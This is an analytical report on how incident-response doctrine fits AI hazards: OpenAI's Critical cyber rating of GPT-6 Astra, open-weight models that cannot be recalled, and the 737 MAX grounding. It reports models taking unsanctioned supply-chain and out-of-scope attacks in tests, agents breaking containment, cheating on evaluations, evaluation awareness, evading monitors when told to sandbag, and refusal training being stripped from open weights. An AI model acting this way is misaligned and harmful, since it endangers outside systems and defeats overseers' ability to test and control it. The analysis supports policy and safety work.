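OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because users had seen the model misbehave. When OpenAI raised the alarm about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, the model was unreleased and had harmed nobody. The main evidence of an emergency was a set of test results suggesting that Astra could break into well-protected computer systems on its own. There was no intruder to remove or damaged system to restore.

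### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. A model reaches Critical, the top level for cybersecurity, if it can find flaws that the software's makers don't know about and build working attacks on them without human help in "many hardened real-world critical systems." It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

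OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after giving the news to Axios for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security rules, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

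OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes a two-week pause in training partly to the early evidence about Astra and partly to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Delaying Astra before its release was much easier than withdrawing it afterwards would have been, because no hospital or business had built it into its software.

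On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test found and used two V8 flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack that could take over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system.

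In the same statement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests written to get around its safety training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The release began with selected organisations on 3 September, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had "broadly deployed", so the lasting restriction was on hacking, not on the model as a whole. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that Astra would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, while OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits and planned to open more complex security work to trusted users later.

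### Evidence about what Astra would do unasked

The Critical rating describes Astra's skill, while other tests examined whether it would use that skill without permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system.

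Some runs ended in a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report at launch, records this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in only 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

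A new AISI evaluation published on 28 September found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. All of these results come from simulations, and the drop from 60 runs to 2 in the system card suggests that the rate depends heavily on how testers word the instructions.

### Whether a test result is a cyber incident

Astra's rating doesn't fit PPD-41's main definition, which requires a network event that actually or imminently endangers computers. The attacks in OpenAI's tests hit test systems, and a model that its developer has locked away is not an imminent danger to anyone else's network, at least as most people use the word "imminent".

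The White House added that an incident may include a vulnerability that "a threat source" could exploit. The flaws Astra found fit this description because they were weaknesses in real software that any hacker who discovered them could have used. OpenAI said it was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. But if the flaws are the incident, the incident ends when the maintainers fix them, even though Astra can still find others.

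On a broader reading, the vulnerability lies in OpenAI's own defences, since the vulnerability sentence also covers weak security procedures and "internal controls". The work that OpenAI paused in August did not meet its new security rules, and a thief might have exploited such gaps to steal Astra's weights. The White House never defined "threat source", so an official could even argue that the model itself is one, given that agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out through this kind of gap in July. This reading is the most useful because it gives responders something definite to inspect. But once OpenAI had closed its gaps, no vulnerability would remain, even though the model would be just as good at hacking.

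Testing can also cause an ordinary incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. PPD-41's definition would clearly cover such an event, whereas the same agents in a closed simulation would have produced only a worrying score.

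The OECD's database covers hazards as well as incidents, so it can include a case like Astra. Its entry on the launch notes that nobody had reported harm from the model but that it could cause serious harm. PPD-41 has no category for hazards, apart from the sentence on vulnerabilities.

### What responders would have to do

If officials treated the rating as a significant cyber incident, they would have trouble naming an affected entity, since nobody had been harmed. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it held the model and the evidence. But the affected entity usually decides what to disclose, so choosing OpenAI would give the company that created the danger the most control over who hears about it. Other candidates are the software makers whose products Astra had broken and everyone who runs a browser, though the latter is a less useful choice.

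The FBI would have almost nothing to investigate, because building a capable model is not a crime and no evidence pointed to a theft. PPD-41 also asks threat responders to find ways "to mitigate the immediate threat", but in August OpenAI controlled every such measure. The FBI could still prepare for attempts to steal the weights. OpenAI's analysis lists two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could act without authorisation. The FBI's ordinary work applies to the first, once someone attempts it.

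Intelligence support would have more to do than in the earlier cases, because it includes analyzing threat trends and other developers may soon match Astra's new ability. AISI has estimated that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern held, analysts could tell defenders roughly when hostile groups might have a model like Astra that no company controls.

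Asset response would have the most to do, because much of it can begin before an attack. CISA could help software makers fix the flaws Astra had found, urge operators of old systems to replace them, and ask OpenAI to give the most exposed defenders early access. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, did a small part of this work. Its *Preparing for Impact* (2026), issued on 4 September, passed on OpenAI's rating to administrators and advised them to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks.

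This kind of asset response repairs systems that Astra might attack but does nothing to Astra itself. It also has no natural end, because nobody can list all the flaws that the model could find.

### What officials knew and could do

It is hard to establish what OpenAI told US officials, or when. On 7 August the company promised to test the model with "relevant government agencies" but named none. Its longer statement of 1 September mentioned no agencies. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the US government among Astra's first testers. That would fit OpenAI's promise, but the post is weak evidence. The British government's part is clearer, because the system card published on launch day contained AISI's findings.

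Testing a model before release gives officials information but not the power to stop the release. PPD-41 doesn't give them that power either, and none of its lines of effort includes delaying a product. Even if no incident was declared, the Cyber Response Group could have discussed Astra at one of its regular meetings, and agencies could have warned the public or declined to use the model. The section on the Boeing 737 MAX covers whether officials have other legal powers to withdraw a model. In its public statements, OpenAI presented the release as its own decision, made under its own framework.

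### Why a rating is a probability

People investigating a break-in usually work from traces of something that has happened. If a stolen password appears in a server's log, somebody used it, and the investigators only have to find out who it was and what else they did.

Part of the evidence on Astra is nearly as solid. An exploit either takes over the browser or doesn't, and a model can't fake success if the testers check properly, so OpenAI could be sure that Astra had broken those particular targets. But the rating refers to "many" critical systems, which is a prediction from a sample of tests. The reason for concern, that somebody might misuse the ability or the model might use it unasked, is a prediction that goes even further beyond the tests.

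Tests can overstate a model's ability, as OpenAI feared when Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but they can also understate it. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompts, more time or extra training might bring out abilities that its testers missed. Safety training can also hide ability, because refusals earn no marks. On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent.

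Cheating causes a similar problem. METR measures a model by its 50 percent time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks, and METR published three estimates from the same data (METR, 2026).

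| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. If a government had promised to act when a model could do a week's work, its officials would not have known whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed the line. There are sensible arguments for each way of counting. An attempt that broke the rules does not show that the model can do the task as set, but a hacker would not care about the rules. AISI also found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

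### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested. This matters more for tests of conduct, where a model may behave well because of the test, than for tests of skill, where the main danger is that it holds back.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model to measure how often the model's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be under evaluation. Astra's did in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran its own scenarios and found such awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's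 alignment in either direction.

These figures count only what Astra wrote down, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models had. When testers asked for odd things, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters while solving a problem, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to do badly on a test without getting caught, Astra could evade monitors designed to detect this. Most of the evasion OpenAI has seen came when it instructed the model to try, and Astra seems unable to hide long, complicated reasoning. Still, a clean record is weaker evidence about Astra than it would have been about its predecessors.

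After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI placed a vulnerable server beside the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking in July, to see whether models would attack the server instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, tried to attack it in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In its own simulations, however, AISI saw Astra attack out-of-scope targets. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

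AISI's results may also be less alarming than they look because Astra's reasoning often questioned whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, it might not attack real ones. But AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in real incidents. A model that misbehaves only when it believes its targets are simulated would still be dangerous if it were sometimes wrong.

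### How far a positive result should move officials

Some invented numbers show how much doubt an apparently good test can leave. Suppose that 10 percent of new models really are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also, wrongly, 10 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe models. So 80 of the 170 flagged models are dangerous, which is about 47 percent:

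0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The test result raised the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 to 47 percent, but an official who treated every flagged model as dangerous would still be wrong slightly more often than right. A second positive result from an equally accurate test would raise the probability to about 88 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. It would add much less if both tests were built from the same leaked material.

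A pass is also less reassuring if models can hide what they can do. With the same invented numbers, a model that passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If deliberate underperformance cut the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, that chance would rise to 6.9 percent, and nobody could tell from the score.

By 1 September the evidence on Astra was much stronger than a single positive test, because OpenAI had several kinds of result, including working exploits. The situation on 7 August was closer to the example. OpenAI acted then on the weak standard of not being able to rule something out, and took steps it could reverse if the worry proved groundless. This is a good way to handle a probability, because pausing some internal work causes little disruption compared with the harm if the worry is justified. A pause therefore makes sense at well under 47 percent, but cutting off millions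 of users would need stronger evidence.

PPD-41 is less flexible. A cyber incident becomes significant when it is "likely" to cause demonstrable harm. If officials took "likely" to mean more than 50 percent, a 47 percent chance that a model is dangerous would not qualify, and the chance that it will hurt someone is lower still. One of the directive's principles tells agencies to match their response to the risk, which would suit a test result well, but it applies only once there is a cyber incident.

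### Thresholds agreed in advance

Officials will probably lose weeks if they have to debate what a score means after it arrives. The usual remedy is to agree beforehand what actions a given result will lead to. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call these arrangements "if-then commitments" and compare the tests to tripwires. The plan only fixes who will do what when a dangerous ability appears, so nobody has to predict when that will happen.

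OpenAI's framework is a commitment of this kind, and in August it triggered the security rules, the pauses and the extra monitoring. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI probably would not have taken on all of this so quickly if it had first had to decide what "too good at hacking" meant.

One objection is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and decided that its own safeguards were enough. The Critical level did not prohibit release, and Astra went on sale 27 days after the first warning. The threshold also uses words such as "many" and "hardened", which leave a lot to judgement. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary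 restraint.

Outside testers only partly make up for this. They depend on the developer for access, and both Apollo and AISI had limited time with Astra. They also may not be free to publish. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information.

OpenAI deserves some credit here. It gave its model the highest rating, which delayed a valuable product, and it published AISI's unflattering findings in the system card. It also tested how Astra behaved, although the Critical rating concerned only Astra's capabilities. A company bent on evading its commitments would probably have done none of this. But one company made these good decisions in one summer, and a rival with a looser threshold could have released a similar model without announcing anything.

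Mengesha and colleagues want governments to harmonise, verify and enforce the developers' thresholds, and to decide who will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses one. The tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that such a scheme would need to specify how to score cheating and refusals, since either can move a model across a threshold, and what to do when results are ambiguous. OpenAI's rule of 7 August, to act as though the model had crossed the threshold until better evidence arrives, seems reasonable for ambiguous results. That rule would produce false alarms, so the first steps should be easy to reverse.

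A government scheme would also make it harder for a developer to change the terms by itself. On 18 August, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect what future models can do. It may have had good reasons, because the framework was not designed around the dangers of training and testing a model inside the company. But anyone who relied on the old thresholds would want to compare them with the new ones, and only OpenAI has a duty to do that.

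## Published model weights, which cannot be recalled

When OpenAI became worried about Astra in August 2026, it could restrict the model because it held the weights. A developer that has published its weights cannot restrict the copies other people hold. Two companies have tried to withdraw a model after the public had copies, and both failed, though they removed many of the copies.

### Meta's takedown requests for LLaMA

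On 24 February 2023 Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole set of models on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and GitHub.

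Meta relied on copyright law. It asked Hugging Face to take down a page offering the model, and a member of the site's staff posted the request publicly (osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*). Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. In a notice on 20 March, Meta (2023) accused GitHub of hosting the material or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, which included the one Meta had complained about and other users' copies of it.

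Takedown notices work on companies that have a legal address and a reason to comply. They did nothing about the BitTorrent links to Meta's leaked model, and CyberScoop found soon after the leak that several of them made it easy to download. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive about the model's "unrestrained availability" (letter published by Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They accused the company of carelessness and had not measured how many copies remained, but by then nobody seems to have been claiming that the recall had worked.

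### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 deliberately published its weights. In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported finding many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had partly used to train the Stable Diffusion models, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel later urged companies to stop distributing the "tainted models".

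In late August 2024 the New York company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, and did not mention the abuse material. IEEE Spectrum, which had been asking companies about the model, called the removal a success but found the same model still available on Civitai, another site for sharing models, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

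The model was also back on Hugging Face within about ten days, re-uploaded by a community account devoted to "legacy deprecated" Stable Diffusion models. In April 2025, Hugging Face's download counter for that copy showed 3.77 million. This is not a count of people, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, but the model was clearly still in heavy use.

Removal can also prompt people to make more copies. After Civitai deleted models that generated images of real people, volunteers uploaded them to Hugging Face under generic names and kept a separate index so that others could find them, according to 404 Media.

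Meta and Runway made their models harder to find, which probably put off casual users. Neither could delete the copies people had already downloaded, and a person who wants a model for a harmful purpose is the least likely to give up after one dead link.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger in publishing weights depends on what the model can do. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were weak by the standards of 2026, but open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. Several groups have estimated this lag by finding how long ago a closed model first matched the open one's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks it with an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, uses AISI's own hacking exercises. The news digest Signal and Syntax summarises a May 2026 result from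 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

| Who measured | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
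| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI based the 4 to 7 month lag on two kinds of exercise. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI warned that the closed models released in April 2026 had made unusually large jumps that open models might not repeat.

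A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can write attacks on known browser flaws and was later used on Astra. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, higher than GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. The leading American models averaged about 76 percent, The Decoder reports.

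Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests in which it wrote complete browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview out of general release in April because of its capabilities. By the end of August, anybody could download a model that did about as well on this test.

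Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the view that open weights are dangerous. But Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular independently reached a similar judgement. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open-weight model, and refused none of them. In a separate test, the model looked for flaws in open-source code, and its memory of code from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such tests may therefore exaggerate how well it would do against software it has never seen.

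### What happens to each step of the response

A developer can easily contain a model that runs on its own servers by changing the instructions, blocking a user or switching the model off. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options, and the ability to monitor use, once the weights are public. Responders can still ask hosting sites to remove the files, as Meta did, and the sites can recognise exact copies by their digital fingerprints. But even slight retraining changes a copy's fingerprint, so a search for the original fingerprint would miss the hundreds of derivatives that IEEE Spectrum found on Civitai.

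Eradication fails for a reason that simple arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that there are 10,000 independent copies of a model, and that responders have a 99.9 percent chance of deleting each one, which is far better than anyone has managed. The expected number of survivors is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

and the chance that no copy survives is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.005 percent.

Responders would need about a 99.993 percent chance of deleting each copy to have even a 50 percent chance of deleting them all.

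Real copies are not independent. Many sit on the same site, and one notice can remove hundreds together, as happened on GitHub. The expected number of survivors would still be 10, but the chance of deleting everything would be higher, because deletions would succeed or fail in groups. In other respects the example understates the difficulty, since it assumes that responders know where every copy is and that nobody makes new ones while they work. A single surviving copy is enough to replace all the others, because copying a file takes almost no effort.

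Published model weights differ from most of what responders remove in being dangerous wherever they are. An intruder's malicious program is dangerous to a company because it is on the company's server, so deleting it there solves the company's problem even if the intruder keeps the original.

Individual victims can recover. If somebody uses an open-weight model to hack a hospital, the hospital can rebuild its servers from backups, and the FBI can look for the attacker. But neither the rebuilding nor an arrest affects other attackers' copies of the model. Such attacks are already happening. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike researchers found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

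The developer cannot restore an earlier version for everyone the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can publish a safer version, but only people who want it will switch. CrowdStrike's customers wanted to delete the faulty file from their computers in July 2024, but someone who values a model for its dangerous abilities will keep using that model.

The incident would also have no clear end. Officials could dissolve a coordination group under PPD-41 while people were still misusing the model, but the danger would fade only gradually, as defences improved or newer models made the old one uninteresting. The review that follows would therefore take place before the problem was over.

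### Safeguards that retraining can remove

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals generally don't stay in every copy, which makes the number of copies matter more. AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and its 2026 tests of open models went ahead "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused much less often but still did most ordinary tasks as well as before. These findings are unsurprising because developers add refusal late in training, on top of abilities the model already has.

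A more promising approach is never to teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models were as good as unfiltered ones at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by the usual methods, which developers apply after the main training.

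The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore does less against someone who already has the right documents than against a novice who relies on the model's knowledge. The models were also small, and a state or a rich company could do more retraining than the researchers attempted.

Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing much about dangerous pathogens, but finding a flaw in a program and fixing it take nearly the same skill. Ding and Anderson report that two Chinese developers have still tried to limit their models' hacking abilities. Tencent reduced those of Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI,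 who considers removing such material from the training data a good balance of cost and effectiveness but says that no method eliminates the risk. They do not report how much retraining would restore what the two companies removed.

Research on repairing models is relevant too, because a repair that survives further training would also survive some tampering. The most durable repair that He and colleagues tested resisted some kinds of further training much better than others. This evidence suggests that tamper-resistant safeguards make misuse harder, perhaps much harder. But they have to be in place before publication, so they cannot help responders once a model has been published.

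### Why stolen weights belong here

If someone breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights of a closed model, the incident fits the doctrine's first two assumptions because there is an intrusion and a thief. The FBI can investigate, and responders can remove the intruder and close the route in. The thief will still have the model after the developer's systems are restored.

No stolen data can be recalled, but companies can make much of it worthless by changing passwords and cancelling payment cards. Developers have no comparable way to disable stolen weights, which work as well for the thief as for the developer and need no connection to the developer's servers. Eradication would restore the victim's network but would not address the main harm.

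Stolen weights may be easier to contain than published ones. A spy agency or criminal group has a reason to keep a valuable stolen model secret, so for some time there may be only a few copies, all in one place. Investigators who found that place quickly might be able to seize every copy, which makes attribution more valuable here than in any case the doctrine was written for. But they could not confirm that they had them all. The LLaMA leak began with Meta giving the model to approved researchers, not with a theft, but it shows how quickly a restricted model can become public. After a theft, officials would be prudent to pursue the thief while preparing for the weights to be published.

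### The case for open release

AISI describes the risk of publishing highly capable hacking models as "persistent and irreversible", but it also lists benefits of open weights. An organisation can run such a model privately, without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and pay only for computing. Some safety research needs direct access to weights. The developer cannot later change or withdraw the model, which is part of what makes it useful to a hospital or laboratory but also prevents a recall.

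At list prices, a single run of AISI's network attack exercise cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lower prices help both attackers and small security teams.

The best example of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in its response to the July 2026 intrusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports Delangue's argument that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. It also quotes a reply from Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' safety practices. He thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, but they apply to different defenders, because Hugging Face has engineers who could set up a model on their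 own machines during an emergency and most hospitals do not.

If American companies don't publish model weights, developers can still use Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that developers worldwide already build mainly on Chinese open models, which independent tests have found easier to misuse than American ones. It proposes giving American companies antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Publishing a model adds little danger if a comparable one is already available, which is the strongest reason not to treat every open release as a crisis.

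That reasoning is weakest for a model that goes beyond everything already published. Because a developer can publish such a model later but cannot recall it once it is published, delay is favoured when the evidence is unclear. A permanent ban is not, because the same model will be less dangerous once defenders have had time to prepare.

Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time vetted security partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The delay was voluntary, and it was short compared with the months that many organisations take to install a fix. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models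 for cyber risk reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web, even though their release cannot be undone.

### Hardening likely targets during the lag

If responders cannot remove the model, they have to make it less useful to attackers. Most of this work is asset response, and AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare for it. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months after Astra's release in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are a planning assumption more than a forecast, since the lag could easily change.

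Officials could use such a date to set priorities. Owners who can update their systems in a few weeks need prompting to do so, while old equipment in hospitals or water plants may take longer than the whole lag to replace and has to come off the internet in the meantime. Fixes also have to reach users faster than before. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Anthropic ran similar experiments with its own models and concluded that anyone who has not yet installed a fix faces a much larger threat than before.

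### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can also let defenders use a powerful model before anyone else has one like it. Anthropic reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that in April, with access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

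These figures count bugs fixed and are only weak evidence of how many attacks the fixes prevented. Mozilla is also close to an ideal recipient, because it has skilled staff and its software updates itself. An early-access programme would help a regional hospital mainly through the companies that write the hospital's software, so it is probably better to invite those companies than the hospital.

### Biological and computing chokepoints

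A person who gets advice from a model on making a pathogen still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening remains useful after a model's weights are published, because it works regardless of which model gave the advice or how many copies exist. However, a buyer can go to the least careful supplier, and screening does nothing about hacking, which needs no physical materials.

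Limiting access to computing power is a weaker way to control models that are already public. The largest public models need expensive servers, so cloud companies could refuse to run them for suspicious customers. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip perform as well as the best models did a year or less earlier.

Governments have more influence over future models than over those already published. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was already late, and one source told Reuters that the rule could push it into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing,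 its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about six months. Such delays would give defenders more time. Domestic Chinese chips may eventually replace the lost computing power, and Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in deciding whether they can.

China has its own reasons to slow the release of model weights. In August 2026, Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In November Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing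 its open AI (yet)*, reads the October proposal as a sign that the government can stop the release of weights abroad, not that it is about to. No export ban would affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people outside China already have.

### Planning without an end date

Officials could set dates to review the incident rather than declare it over when the headlines stop, as those used to incidents that close will be tempted to do. At each review, an agency such as CISA would ask what the best open-weight models can now do, which targets remain exposed and whether the lag has changed, then scale the work up or down. It would hold the review early if a new release clearly outperformed its predecessors. PPD-41's coordination groups are temporary, so the work would probably fall to ordinary programmes with permanent staff and budgets. Legislatures fund emergencies more readily than permanent programmes.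 Damage from an open model would make the argument for funding easier, but the best time to ask may be during the lag, before that damage occurs.

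## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding, a response to a hazard

Aviation regulators have long dealt with dangers that nobody intended and that will not go away by themselves. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a dangerous flaw in a type of aircraft, it can order every operator to fix the flaw or stop flying the aircraft, without first establishing who was at fault. The best-known use of such powers came in March 2019, when regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people.

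Some AI executives and lawmakers want to copy this hazard-centric approach. The MAX is a good case for judging it, partly because the FAA handled the hazard badly. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft after the first crash but chose a weaker measure.

### Two findings, neither about a person

The FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Under Part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product (an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance) has an unsafe condition and that others of the same design are likely to have or develop it. A part that wears out too soon, a software error or sabotage at the factory could each lead to both findings.

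A directive sets out inspections, limits on operation, or repairs. Anyone who operates the aircraft must comply, and each flight that breaks the directive is a separate violation. Owners who have modified their aircraft must still comply, and must ask the FAA for approval if the modification interferes with the repair. Anyone may propose a different way to reach an acceptable level of safety, and may use it once the responsible FAA manager agrees. An owner can usually fly an unrepaired aircraft to a repair shop, though the FAA may add conditions or refuse.

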